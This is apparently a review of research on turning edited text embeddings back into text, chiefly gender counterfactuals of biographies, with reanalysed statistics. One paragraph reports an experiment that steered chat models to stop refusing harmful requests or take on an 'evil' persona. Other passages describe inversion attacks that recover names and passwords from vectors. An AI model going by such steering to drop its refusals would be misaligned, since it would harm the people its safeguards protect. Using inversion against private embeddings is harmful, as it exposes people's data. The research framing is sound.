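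Morris and colleagues tested whether adding random noise to GTR vectors defends against inversion with ten rounds of correction.

With no noise, BLEU averaged 80.4. It fell to 72.3 with noise of standard deviation 0.001 in each coordinate, and to 10.3 with 0.01. (The paper's text gives the first noise level as 0.1, but its table gives 0.001.) The noise barely affected a search engine using the same vectors, whose quality score fell only from 0.302 to 0.296. Seputis and colleagues found the same overall pattern on five collections.

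For a vector of length 1 with GTR's 768 coordinates, noise of 0.01 leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.96 to the original, which is more than enough change to blur the difference between Ebingen and Egeland. But a BLEU of 10.3 is worse than the 31.9 that the base model got from clean vectors without correction, though on different texts, so noise seems to do more than remove fine detail. The inverter had trained only on clean vectors and may handle others badly. Morris and colleagues suggest that an inverter trained on noisy vectors could do better, and training one to handle edited vectors might help too.

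Rounding had a similar effect. When Seputis and colleagues stored each coordinate in 8 bits, which allows 256 values, BLEU on a collection of debate arguments fell from 59.1 to 19.0, while search quality stayed at 0.281. Anyone editing vectors should therefore keep them at full precision. An edit can likewise pass the usual tests of an embedding, such as search quality, and still scramble the wording of the decoded text.

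Random noise is an imperfect substitute for an edit because it moves a vector in a meaningless direction, while an edit such as the mean difference moves it towards the vectors of real texts. An edit should therefore do less damage than noise of the same size, but measuring how much less requires experiments on edited vectors.

### Which details go missing

Inverters usually keep the topic but lose details, and how many they lose depends heavily on correction. Morris and colleagues decoded 32-token clinical notes into which other researchers had inserted invented names. The base model recovered 10.8% of full names. With correction, vec2text recovered 89.2%, although it got only 26% of the notes entirely right. When it missed a name, it often produced a similar one, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson".

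In a study of gender, a slightly wrong surname rarely matters, but a wrong first name can, because first names indicate gender. The base model recovered 40% of first names in these notes, and the full procedure recovered 94%. With a weak inverter, the gender in some biographies could change or become ambiguous before anyone edits their representations. This would show up in the reconstruction baseline D(h).

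In the clinical notes, vec2text recovered specialist terms less well than general ones. Words like "arrived" and "transferred" were the most likely to be recovered, and terms such as "hypoxic" or phrases that included a clock time were the least likely. Vec2text also tended to do better on words that were common in its training data. Passwords are an extreme case, since they hardly resemble language. Seputis and colleagues recovered none of them from GTR vectors, but recovered 36% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones from ada-002 vectors.

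Elaasar and Lopes did not count lost names or numbers, but they print examples that show other kinds of error:

- *Scope.* A question about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults came back from OpenAI's encoder as one about its symptoms and treatment. GTR's version left out "in adults".
- *Modifiers.* A question about managing a "distributed engineering team" lost the word "engineering" with both commercial encoders.
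- *Word order.* A sentence about a novel published in London in 1847 kept its facts, but with OpenAI's encoder the city moved to the end.

These examples are hand-picked, and some fall outside the length limits of the main test, so they don't show how common each error is. But they do show why a high similarity score is weak evidence of a faithful text. Every category of prose scored above 87 out of 100 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, even where inverters had recovered fewer than one text in ten exactly. Such a score would also stay high if every "he" in a biography were changed to "she", so it can't be relied on to reveal unintended changes.

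The reconstruction of the team-management question also used more conventional wording, phrasing it as a request for "best practices". Elaasar and Lopes caution that their examples do not establish a general drift towards stock phrasing. Such a drift would matter because a classifier that responds to style would give different outputs for s and s′ even if the edit had no effect. Comparing s′ with D(h) instead of s would remove at least part of that difference.

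### Inverters that need less training

Vec2text needs two new models for every encoder. A privacy attacker may not be able to collect millions of text-vector pairs to train them, so several recent methods try to use fewer. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that every reconstruction attack it reviews still needs either access to the encoder or a set of texts paired with their vectors. Researchers who edit vectors from their own encoder have both, so these methods would mainly save them time.

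*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) trains a decoder once, for its own encoder. To read vectors from another encoder, it uses a small number of paired examples to fit a linear map from that encoder's space into its own. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses no trained decoder. An ordinary language model proposes continuations of a sentence, a local encoder turns them into vectors, and a linear map predicts the vectors the target encoder would give them. The method sends the most promising candidates to the target encoder and uses the vectors it returns to improve the map. It then extends the sentences that score best on a mixture of fluency and similarity to the target vector.

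Kim and colleagues compared the methods on GTR vectors of MS MARCO texts, giving vec2text and ALGEN 1,000 pairs from the target encoder. On BLEU-2, which counts only matching single words and pairs of words, Zero2Text scored 11.0, ALGEN 2.4 and vec2text 2.6. The average cosine similarity between the decoded text and the target was 0.75 for Zero2Text, 0.56 for ALGEN and 0.17 for vec2text.

The comparison shows that vec2text fails without enough training on the right encoder, but it doesn't show that Zero2Text is the better inverter in general. This vec2text was trained on 1,000 pairs from a different kind of text, compared with five million for the original GTR inverter, and it produced gibberish in the paper's printed example. The released inverter, trained on the full data, reached a BLEU of 97.3 on Wikipedia passages, and BLEU is the stricter score.

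A similarity of 0.75 is low for counterfactuals. In one example with another encoder, the original text describes BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, and its use in the heating and ventilation industry. Zero2Text's version mentions BACnet and building automation but adds that BACnet is the most widely used protocol in the building industry. This would still be useful to an attacker, but if decoding alone changes the text this much, a reader comparing s with s′ would struggle to tell which differences came from an edit to the vector.

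*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) instead describes an inverter that starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over a few passes, using the target vector to adjust every layer of the network. It needs millions of pairs for training but never calls the encoder while decoding. Its token accuracies of 76% to 81% come from the training data, so they do not show how well it would do on new texts. The highest exact-match rate in the paper is 13.1%. Xiao says the inverter does worse than vec2text partly because it never checks whether its output maps back to the target vector.

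All of these methods decode a single vector that represents a whole text. *ctELM* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that text can also be recovered from the separate vectors BERT computes for each token. That problem is easier because every token has its own vector.

### Decoding towards an edited target

Nothing in vec2text requires the target to be the vector of a real text. The corrector takes whatever vector it is given and tries to write something closer to it. Suppose the current guess happens to be the original text s, and the target is the edited vector h′. The third input to the corrector is then

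h′ − enc(s) = f(h) − h

which is the edit itself. For the plain shift from men's biographies to women's, it is the mean difference between the two groups. The corrector has learned from millions of examples which rewordings close which gaps, so if changing "he" to "she" moves a text's vector in that direction, it should tend to make that change.

Some of the evidence for this comes from unedited vectors. When Morris and colleagues started the correction from random tokens, the corrector recovered 50.0% of the texts exactly after 20 rounds, compared with 51.6% when it started, as usual, from the base model's guess. The target vector evidently affects the result far more than the initial text does.

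*Interpreting Conversational Dense Retrieval by Rewriting-Enhanced Inversion of Session Embedding* (Cheng, Mao and Dou, 2024) comes closer to the case of an edited vector, because it uses vec2text on vectors from a model the inverter was not trained on. Cheng and colleagues worked with search systems that encode a whole conversation as one vector. The conversation encoder begins as a copy of an ordinary query encoder and then gets further training. They trained vec2text on vectors from the query encoder and used it to decode vectors from the conversation encoder.

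They then encoded the decoded text with the query encoder and searched with the result. A score for how high the first relevant passage ranked fell from 74.9 to 74.2 on one benchmark and from 49.5 to 47.6 on another, and stayed at 54.7 on a third, so the decoded text had kept nearly everything that mattered for the search. This evidence is favourable but limited. The conversation encoder in these tests was trained to imitate the vectors of human-written queries, so its outputs should lie close to the vectors of real texts. A search can also succeed with the wrong wording, so the scores are weak evidence about whether small details were preserved.

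In their main version, Cheng and colleagues also replaced the base model's guess with a readable query from a separate rewriting model, to make the final text clearer. The equivalent for a counterfactual would be to start from the original biography, which might help preserve names and dates because the corrector would begin with the correct ones. The random-start experiment suggests that the benefit would be small when some text matches the vector exactly, but the starting point could affect the result more when no text does.

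More rounds and a wider beam bring the decoded text closer to h′, which reduces inversion error but reproduces any intervention error more faithfully.

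## What did the first full edit-and-decode experiment find?

Avitan and colleagues were the first to edit the representations of thousands of texts and decode them all back into text. Readers saw the intended gender in more than 80% of the texts decoded after MiMiC or MiMiC+. But they often found the decoded texts harder to read than the originals, and in some printed examples the person's occupation changed along with the pronouns.

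### The biographies and the inverter

The texts came from Bias in Bios, a collection of short English biographies from the web. Each has a binary gender label and one of 28 occupation labels. The version that Saillenfest describes has 255,710 biographies for training, 39,369 for development and 98,344 for testing.

The median biography has 72 tokens, so Avitan and colleagues built an inverter for texts of up to 64 tokens, twice the limit of the original GTR inverter. Their analysis of word changes covers only the 37% of development biographies that fit within this limit (7,578 about men and 6,982 about women). The longer biographies it excludes are harder to decode.

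They trained the base model for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on passages from Natural Questions, the collection of Wikipedia text that Morris and colleagues had used, and then for 20 epochs on biographies. Each decoding used 20 rounds of correction and a beam width of 4.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the corrector. Its appendix describes one trained for 10 epochs on biographies, while the main text names the Natural Questions corrector of Morris and colleagues. The released version of that corrector, *jxm/gtr__nq__32__correct* on Hugging Face, is for 32-token passages, as its name indicates. It would probably do worse on biographies twice as long. The appendix seems more likely to be right, because several of the printed texts run well past 32 tokens. Both accounts would be true if the team had trained the released corrector further, but the paper doesn't describe this.

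Avitan and colleagues report no BLEU score or exact-recovery rate for this inverter, so readers have to judge its accuracy indirectly. The printed examples help only a little, because none includes the original, the reconstruction and the edited version together. The Barry Wax example has no reconstruction, and the other twelve, which the paper describes as a random sample, have no original.

### Decoding made the texts more predictable

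As one automatic check, Avitan and colleagues used Mistral 7B and the older GPT-2 to measure perplexity, which reflects how well a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 18 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely ones.

| Texts | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 22.62 | 104.67 |
| Reconstructions, no edit | 18.17 | 52.58 |
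| Decoded after LEACE | 18.82 | 53.42 |
| Decoded after MiMiC | 18.29 | 51.55 |
| Decoded after MiMiC+ | 19.14 | 48.84 |

Measured with Mistral, decoding without edits lowered perplexity by 4.45, and the edits raised it by between 0.12 and 0.97. Measured with GPT-2, texts decoded after MiMiC and MiMiC+ had slightly lower perplexity than those decoded without edits. So the edits made little difference to fluency, at least as measured by perplexity.

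The larger drop in perplexity is between the originals and the reconstructions. Avitan and colleagues suggest that decoding simplifies the text. Lower perplexity is not necessarily an improvement, because stock phrases and repetition are also easy to predict. One reconstruction, about a data privacy lawyer, uses "best practices" three times in a single sentence. A few originals with very unpredictable contents, such as licence numbers, may also account for part of the drop, because they can raise the average a lot. Still, the figures suggest that this inverter drifts towards conventional wording, and they are stronger evidence of such drift than the examples in Elaasar and Lopes's study.

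### Which gender readers saw

Five native English speakers, recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, compared originals with decoded counterfactuals. They saw the two texts in random order and judged which was more readable, which was more grammatical, and whether the gender of the person in each was male, female or unclear.

The table gives the percentage of answers to the third question.

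| Edit | Original: male / female / unclear | Decoded: male / female / unclear |
|---|---|---|
| MiMiC, woman to man | 3 / 97 / 0 | 82 / 17 / 1 |
| MiMiC, man to woman | 90 / 10 / 0 | 9 / 86 / 5 |
| MiMiC+, woman to man | 12 / 87 / 1 | 84 / 16 / 0 |
| MiMiC+, man to woman | 91 / 9 / 0 | 9 / 88 / 3 |
| LEACE on women's texts | 11 / 85 / 4 | 66 / 26 / 8 |
| LEACE on men's texts | 92 / 5 / 3 | 64 / 32 / 4 |

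MiMiC clearly works by this measure. Readers saw a man in 3% of the women's original biographies and 82% of the edited ones, and a woman in 10% of the men's original biographies and 86% of the edited ones. The 86% is close to the best one could expect, since readers' answers matched the gender label for only 90% of the men's unedited biographies.

MiMiC+ pushes the vector a further two mean differences in the same direction, but its success rates for perceived gender are only two percentage points higher, which could easily be chance with 100 answers per row. Avitan and colleagues report that the stronger push tends to change sentence structure a lot and adds pronouns where none are needed.

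The readers never judged reconstructions, so we don't know how often decoding alone changes the gender. It probably rarely does, since the pronouns in all twelve printed reconstructions match the original label.

The paper also uses a chi-square test on each row to check whether the answers for the originals and the counterfactuals follow the same distribution. All six tests give tiny p-values, including the two for LEACE, which has no target gender. The test therefore shows only that an edit changed the readers' answers, and the percentages are better evidence of a change in the right direction.

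Saillenfest obtained a lower success rate with essentially the same edit, linear optimal transport. Only 65% of the gendered words in the decoded texts matched the target. The two figures measure different things, because a reader can still recognize the subject as a woman despite one stray "he", but that word lowers Saillenfest's score. Saillenfest also used a different inverter, limited to 32 tokens. Avitan and colleagues trained at least their base model on biographies, which may have made its pronouns more consistent.

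### Why LEACE made most people men

LEACE is meant to remove gender from the representation, and in one sense it did, because readers' answers after the edit were almost unrelated to the person's original gender. Readers took the person to be a man in 66% of the texts that had been about women and 64% of those that had been about men. A new chi-square test on these counts, which is not from the paper, shows no clear difference between the two groups (p ≈ 0.37).

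The decoded texts are not neutral, though. Readers marked only 8% and 4% of them as unclear, because the inverter still has to choose pronouns. Correction can't help much with this choice, since the "he" and "she" versions of a text should be about equally close to the erased vector.

The inverter then has to rely on patterns it learned in training. About 52% of the biographies describe men, which is not enough by itself to explain 65%. But vec2text searches for the most probable text instead of sampling, so if "he" is slightly more probable than "she" for many similar vectors, it will write "he" for nearly all of them. The base model was also trained first on Wikipedia, which has many more biographies of men than of women, and this may have strengthened the preference. Avitan and colleagues did not test either explanation.

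Some of the printed texts mix genders. After LEACE, a man's biography begins "She focuses her practice" and then calls the lawyer Mr. Robinson. A woman's biography begins "He has helped hundreds of people" and later names the person as Diana. So even if LEACE had erased gender perfectly, decoding would still have produced gendered texts. A reader who saw only those texts could wrongly conclude that LEACE turns women into men.

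### Did the quality fall?

Avitan and colleagues conclude that their method generally did not make texts less readable or less grammatical. They found two exceptions, both for readability, when MiMiC and MiMiC+ changed women into men. (The proceedings text describes the non-significant results as evidence of a preference for the original, but this looks like an editing slip. An earlier version of the paper, *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024), describes them as showing no significant preference.)

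The data do not support this conclusion, because the tests count ties as votes against the original. Readers could answer that the two texts were equally good, but for each edit the paper tests whether more than half of all 100 answers favoured the original. For women's biographies after LEACE, 55 answers favoured the original's readability, 16 favoured the counterfactual, and 29 were ties. Readers preferred the original more than three times as often as the counterfactual, yet the paper's p-value is 0.18.

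The problem is worse for grammar. At least 59 of the 100 answers must favor the original for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. Readers answered "same" between 45 and 58 times on each grammar question, so they chose one of the two texts at most 55 times. None of the six grammar tests could therefore have detected a decline in quality, even if every reader with a preference had chosen the original.

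The usual remedy is a sign test, which leaves out the ties and tests whether the remaining answers favour one side more than expected by chance. The last column of the table is a new calculation from the published counts and is one-sided, like the paper's tests.

| Edit | Original better | Counterfactual better | Same | Paper's p | Sign test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Readability** | | | | | |
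| LEACE, women's texts | 55 | 16 | 29 | 0.18 | <0.001 |
| LEACE, men's texts | 52 | 28 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| MiMiC, woman to man | 71 | 21 | 8 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| MiMiC, man to woman | 41 | 44 | 15 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| MiMiC+, woman to man | 76 | 14 | 10 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| MiMiC+, man to woman | 41 | 46 | 13 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| **Grammar** | | | | | |
| LEACE, women's texts | 36 | 16 | 48 | 1.00 | 0.004 |
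| LEACE, men's texts | 29 | 13 | 58 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| MiMiC, woman to man | 37 | 6 | 57 | 1.00 | <0.001 |
| MiMiC, man to woman | 30 | 18 | 52 | 1.00 | 0.056 |
| MiMiC+, woman to man | 38 | 13 | 49 | 0.99 | <0.001 |
| MiMiC+, man to woman | 34 | 21 | 45 | 1.00 | 0.052 |

The original now scores significantly better at the 5% level in eight of the twelve comparisons, compared with two in the paper, and the two remaining grammar results are close to significant. Six comparisons stay significant under the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Only readability after a man-to-woman edit shows no sign of decline.

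These p-values are probably too small because the 100 answers may not be independent. The paper reports an agreement score, which only makes sense if several readers rated the same pairs, so the answers may cover fewer than 100 different texts. Agreement was also low for readability (Fleiss' kappa of 0.23) and grammar (0.21), compared with 0.6 for gender, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But low agreement mostly adds noise and wouldn't normally produce a preference as lopsided as 76 to 14.

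The cause of the decline is less clear. Readers compared counterfactuals with originals, so their preference may come from the inverter, the edit or both. All three edits did worse on readability for women's biographies than for men's. Women's biographies may be harder for this inverter to decode, or moving a vector towards the men's side may take it further from ordinary text. Asking the same readers to compare counterfactuals with reconstructions would help separate these explanations.

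Readers were not asked whether the rest of the biography had stayed the same. One practice example in the instructions pairs a man who advises clients on estates, trusts and guardianships with a woman who handles "a variety of medical matters", including elder care and medical malpractice. The sample answers rate the two texts as equally readable and grammatical, which is reasonable. But this means a counterfactual could get full marks from these readers even if it described a different person.

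### Which words changed

To see what else the edits changed, Avitan and colleagues counted words in two sets of decoded texts, one with the edit and one without. The score for a word w amounts to

score(w) = log [ frequency of w after the edit / frequency of w in the reconstructions ]

A word that appears 30 times per 100,000 words after the edit and 10 times per 100,000 in the reconstructions scores log 3, or about 1.1. Using reconstructions as the baseline is the best feature of the design. If the inverter overuses "best practices" with or without the edit, the phrase is equally common in both sets, so its words score close to zero.

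The frequencies of gendered words mostly changed as intended. When MiMiC changed the gender from male to female, "ms", "she's", "mrs" and "herself" became more common, as did the names Marie, Jennifer and Nicole, and "himself" became less common. When it changed the gender from female to male, "mr", "him" and "he's" became more common, as did the names Robert and Stephen.

Other words suggest a change in the person's work. "Newborn" and "geriatric" became more common in the biographies that MiMiC changed from men's to women's, while "founding" and "trustee" became rarer. In those it changed from women's to men's, "developer" and "managers" became more common, and "caring", "elder" and "classrooms" became rarer. MiMiC+ strengthened the pattern by adding "nurses", "parenting" and "maternity" to men's biographies and removing "engineer". Even LEACE, which only erases, made "compassion" and "babies"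 rarer in women's biographies and "authority" more common.

The printed examples show this in individual texts. They include the reconstructions, which makes it easier to distinguish the effect of the edit from the effect of the decoding.

- *A paediatrician.* The reconstruction of Dr. Ahn's biography has a man certified by the American Board of Pediatrics. After MiMiC, a woman has a certificate from the "American Academy of Nurse Practitioners in Pediatrics", although she still went to medical school and completed a residency.
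- *A physician in Arkansas.* The reconstruction gives the man's credentials as MD. After MiMiC+, the woman's are RN, for registered nurse.
- *A scholar of global affairs.* "Dr. Russ Meka" becomes "Ms. Meka" after MiMiC+, though she still has a PhD. Avitan and colleagues report that male doctors' biographies often lose the title "Dr." in this way, but they don't count how often.
- *A nurse named Naomi.* MiMiC should have turned her into a man. The decoded text still calls her "she", but her master's degree in nursing has become one in cardiology.

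Edits moved only four biographies in the sample from man to woman. Two of these describe physicians, and both physicians gained nursing credentials. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but both reconstructions name the right kind of credential, so the edit is a more likely cause than ordinary decoding error. In Naomi's case, the edit changed the content associated with gender but not the pronoun, which is the reverse of what a pronoun-swapping rule would do.

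The word lists are weaker evidence than these comparisons. Avitan and colleagues kept every word with at least five occurrences and ranked the words by their ratio, but they didn't publish the counts or test for significance. Rare words can have a large ratio by chance. Only some of the 30 words in each full list fit the themes that the paper describes. "Patience", for instance, became rarer when men became women, which doesn't fit the stereotype. "She" and "her" are also missing from the 30 words that MiMiC raised most in men's biographies, even though readers saw a woman in 86% of the results, and the paper doesn't explain why.

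Some entries are almost certainly artefacts. The lists contain ten-digit strings such as "1215242727", which look like the American healthcare provider identification numbers found in some of the biographies. Each real number belongs to one person, so the inverter probably invented and reused any string that occurs five or more times. These numbers also have no obvious connection to gender.

"Kau" and "et" became rarer in men's biographies under all three edits. "Ch", "0560", "patience", "theater", "join" and "rather" also became rarer under both MiMiC and LEACE. This agreement between methods doesn't confirm that the words carry gender, because the comparisons all use the same reconstructions as their baseline. If the inverter happened to write "kau" unusually often in the men's reconstructions, the word would seem to become rarer after every edit.

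The baseline also can't remove errors that occur only with edited vectors. If an edit produces an unfamiliar vector and the inverter garbles the passage as a result, the baseline reconstruction will not contain the same mistake, and the analysis will count it as an effect of the edit. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate inverter errors from the effects of the edit.

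### Using the counterfactuals to train a fairer classifier

In their last experiment, Avitan and colleagues added the decoded counterfactuals to the training data of their RoBERTa-based occupation classifier.

They measured bias by comparing true positive rates. For each occupation k, the gap is the difference between the proportion of men and the proportion of women in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly. *Intervention Lens* gives the formula that combines the gaps for K occupations:

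overall gap = √[ (gap₁² + gap₂² + … + gap_K²) / K ]

If a classifier recognized 90% of male surgeons but 70% of female ones, the gap for surgeons would be 20 points. If the only other occupation had no gap, the overall figure would be √((20² + 0²)/2), or about 14, close to the figure for the classifier trained on the original biographies.

| Training data | Accuracy | F1 | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
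| Originals | 86.42 | 79.63 | 14.27 |
| Reconstructions only | 81.52 | 72.08 | 13.69 |
| Originals without gender markers | 85.33 | 77.75 | 11.22 |
| Originals + LEACE counterfactuals | 86.59 | 81.80 | 12.95 |
| Originals + MiMiC counterfactuals | 86.12 | 80.92 | 12.13 |
| Originals + MiMiC+ counterfactuals | 85.76 | 80.31 | 10.59 |

Adding counterfactuals reduced the gap in every case, by 15% with MiMiC and 26% with MiMiC+. Accuracy hardly changed, and F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false positives, rose slightly.

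The paper makes two stronger claims that the table only partly supports. The first is that the counterfactuals reduce bias more than deleting pronouns and other overt gender markers does. Only the MiMiC+ counterfactuals did, since deleting the markers reduced the gap to 11.22, lower than with either LEACE or MiMiC. The second is that augmentation improves the classifier at its main task. F1 rose with all three edits, but accuracy rose only with LEACE.

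A more serious weakness is that no classifier was trained on the originals plus their plain reconstructions. The augmented classifiers had twice as many training texts as the one trained only on originals, and the added counterfactuals were also paraphrases. Paraphrases alone can help a classifier, especially with rare occupations, and might also weaken its reliance on particular words, some of which signal gender. The row for reconstructions only can't substitute for the missing comparison, because that classifier's training data included no originals.

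This control would probably have shown that the edit contributed to the fairness gains. The gap shrank more as the edits got stronger, from LEACE to MiMiC to MiMiC+, and paraphrasing alone wouldn't produce that pattern. The rise in F1 may well have come from having more text, since it was largest with LEACE, the mildest edit, and smallest with MiMiC+.

Even this ordering may not be reliable, because the paper gives the variation among three training runs as between 0.0 and 0.02 without stating units. The variation is negligible if these are percentage points. But researchers often compute such scores on a 0-to-1 scale, where 0.02 would mean two percentage points, more than the difference between any two neighbouring edits.

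Counterfactuals that change a person's occupation are also mislabeled if, as is presumably the case, each one kept the occupation label of its original. Dr. Ahn's text would then have trained the classifier to label someone with a nurse practitioner's certificate as a physician. Such examples could reduce the gender gap by making the classifier rely less on occupational words, which is not the intended mechanism. This might partly explain why MiMiC+ produced the smallest gap and the lowest accuracy of the three.

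Some of the scores may be too high because the classifiers may have been trained on part of the test set. According to the appendix, they were trained on 7,578 men's and 6,982 women's biographies, exactly the numbers of short biographies in the development set, and the scores come from the whole development set. Taken literally, this means that 37% of the test texts were also used in training, but the appendix may give the wrong counts. If the counts are right, the accuracies are too high in every row that includes the originals, and the classifier trained only on reconstructions was at a disadvantage. Its accuracy was 4.9 points lower than that of the classifier trained on originals, a gap that would otherwise be a useful estimate of how much occupational information decoding loses.

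Saillenfest found a larger reduction in the gap without decoding. Training on 50,000 BERT vectors gave a gap of 17.1 points, and adding 50,000 vectors edited by linear optimal transport lowered it to 9.9, a reduction of 42%. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 73.3%, a much larger drop than in the text experiment. The encoders, classifiers and amounts of data all differ, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, but Saillenfest's result shows that counterfactual augmentation can reduce bias without turning the edited vectors back into text.

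## Does the decoded text carry the intended change and nothing else?

An edited vector almost never matches a text exactly, because texts are sparse in the vector space. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible texts of 32 tokens, while a vector with GTR's 768 coordinates can take roughly 10³⁶⁹⁹ values even at 16 bits per coordinate. Saillenfest avoids this problem in theory by treating each text as a small blurred region instead of a point, but an inverter has to return an actual text.

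The decoded text's vector doesn't have to match the edited one exactly if the ideal counterfactual text has a vector very close to it. In practice, success depends on how close the nearest suitable text's vector is to the edited one, and whether the inverter finds that text.

### Why different vectors for different texts are not enough

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only language models, which read from left to right, almost surely compute a different final hidden state for every prompt. This does not guarantee that an edited hidden state has a matching text.

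Nikolaou and colleagues' proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. This kind of smooth function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of falling in it. Some weights give the two prompts different states, which rules out the first possibility. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that training by gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the thin set.

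One study compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same state. Its algorithm, SipIt, recovers a prompt by trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. It recovered every token of 100 GPT-2 prompts, each 20 tokens long.

The theorem shows that no two prompts produce the same state, but not that every state comes from a prompt, so an edited state may not correspond to any prompt. The theorem also doesn't cover GTR, which is an encoder. SipIt needs a hidden state for every token rather than one pooled vector.

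*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) uses the same mathematics to prove nearly the opposite for edited states. After a mean-difference vector is added to a model's hidden states, the probability that the result equals the state produced by any other given prompt is zero. The theorem covers only exact matches, and the paper leaves open how close a prompt's state can come to the edited one.

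Their experiments give a partial answer. They steered three small chat models, either to stop refusing harmful requests or to adopt an "evil" persona, and ran SipIt on the edited states. It found no match even for the first token. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got back the original prompt, and the models answered it as they would without steering. Stronger steering made little difference.

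A weak edit can disappear completely in decoding. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt still recovers the original token if the edit moves the state by less than half the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens.

Gender edits may do better than this. A refusal vector describes how a model will respond, which the wording of the prompt need not express. The mean difference for gender comes from texts that contain different words, so it should at least point towards other texts. Mishra and colleagues also used only ten prompts for each kind of steering, and their search assumed that the new prompt was as long as the old one.

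### How the inverter fills the gaps

Vec2text returns the nearest text it can reach, and that text depends on the inverter as well as the vector. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) makes this point about trained inverters in general, whose output reflects both the target and their training data. If h′ doesn't determine the year of an award, the inverter will probably write a year that was common in similar training texts.

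The problem is older than vec2text. *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision* (2019) studied autoencoders, which compress a sentence into a vector and learn to reconstruct it. It proposed that there are large empty regions between the vectors of real sentences. Changing a sentence's sentiment can move its vector into one of these regions, where the decoder has had no training and may produce poor text.

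In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how badly vec2text handles such vectors by adding random noise to GTR vectors, which moves them away from the vectors of real texts. The table gives the BLEU scores.

| Vectors to decode | Inverter | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Trained on clean vectors | 62.5 |
| Noisy | Trained on clean vectors | 13.5 |
| Noisy | Trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 |
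| Noisy, then partly cleaned by another network | Trained on cleaned vectors | 48.8 |

Training on noisy vectors helped only a little, but moving each vector back towards real texts before decoding helped a lot. The same step might help decode edited vectors, although it could also undo part of the edit. The loss from a real edit is probably smaller than the loss in the table, because the encoder in this experiment also added fresh noise every time vec2text encoded one of its own guesses. Researchers who run the encoder themselves don't have this extra noise.

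An edited vector may still be meaningful even if it is unlike the vectors of real texts. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common kinds of intervention, including the mean difference, and found that all three moved hidden states away from their natural distribution. They consider this harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but harmful if it activates computations that the model never uses on real inputs. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for the harmful kind in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on activity outside the normal range. But both studies concern models that process their own edited states. An inverter is a separate network and may handle unnatural vectors less well.

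### Generating many texts for one vector

A single decoded text doesn't reveal which details come from the vector and which the inverter made up. One way to find out is to generate many texts for the same vector, as Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, did. They define the information in a vector z by the set of inputs that produce nearly the same vector:

{ x : distance(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

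Huang and colleagues train a decoder to generate inputs from a vector z and draw many samples, adding some noise for variety. They then run each sample through f, the part of the original model that computes the vector, and keep the samples whose vectors are within ε of z, where ε is a threshold the researcher chooses. The vector contains whatever the remaining samples have in common.

For example, in a small model trained to add three-digit numbers, the samples for one component all had 6 and 8 as the hundreds digits, while the other digits varied. That component therefore encoded the hundreds digits and little else.

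The same approach could be useful for an edited biography. If nearly all the samples near h′ contain "she" but the year of an award varies, then h′ carries the gender and not the year. If no sample falls within ε of h′, the decoder may be unable to express h′ in text. A sensible ε would be the typical distance between the representation of an unedited biography and that of the inverter's reconstruction.

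Huang and colleagues applied InversionView only to vectors from real inputs, so its use on edited ones is untested. The decoder also needs training on relevant texts. If it systematically misses some texts that match a vector, the vector will seem to contain more information than it does. The largest model they studied had 1.5 billion parameters.

### Scoring decoded biographies against a reference

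Of the two direct studies of gender, only Saillenfest's compares decoded texts with reference counterfactuals. The experiment used 628 test biographies of under 32 tokens, the maximum length in the inverter's training data. These biographies make up well under 1% of the test set and are probably easier to decode than most.

Saillenfest encoded the biographies with GTR, edited their vectors in four ways, and decoded the results with vec2text. The edits were the mean difference, linear optimal transport (MiMiC), MUtE*, and the affine approximation of MUtE*, called its linear surrogate. The references were the original biographies with gendered words swapped by a simple rule.

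Besides BLEU and BERTScore, the table gives ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a decoded text shares with its reference. The gender substitution rate covers a short list of words such as "he", "her", "mr" and "ms". It is the proportion of these words in the decoded texts that match the target gender.

| Vector decoded | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | Gender substitution | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
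| True CFR (vector of the reference text) | 78.68 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mean difference | 61.00 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Linear optimal transport | 60.45 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| MUtE* | 32.93 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Linear surrogate of MUtE* | 31.18 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

For the "True CFR" (counterfactual representation) row, Saillenfest encoded each reference text and decoded the resulting vector without editing it, so any loss in this row is inversion error. In the report's notation, the row is D(enc(s*)), with the rule-based reference used in place of the ideal counterfactual s*.

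This row separates the two kinds of error fairly well for gender. The inverter gets 98% of gendered words right when given the vector of a real text with the target gender, but only 46% when given a vector edited by mean difference. Ordinary decoding errors can't explain such a large gap, so the edited vectors must differ from those of the reference texts in a way that affects the pronouns, which is intervention error.

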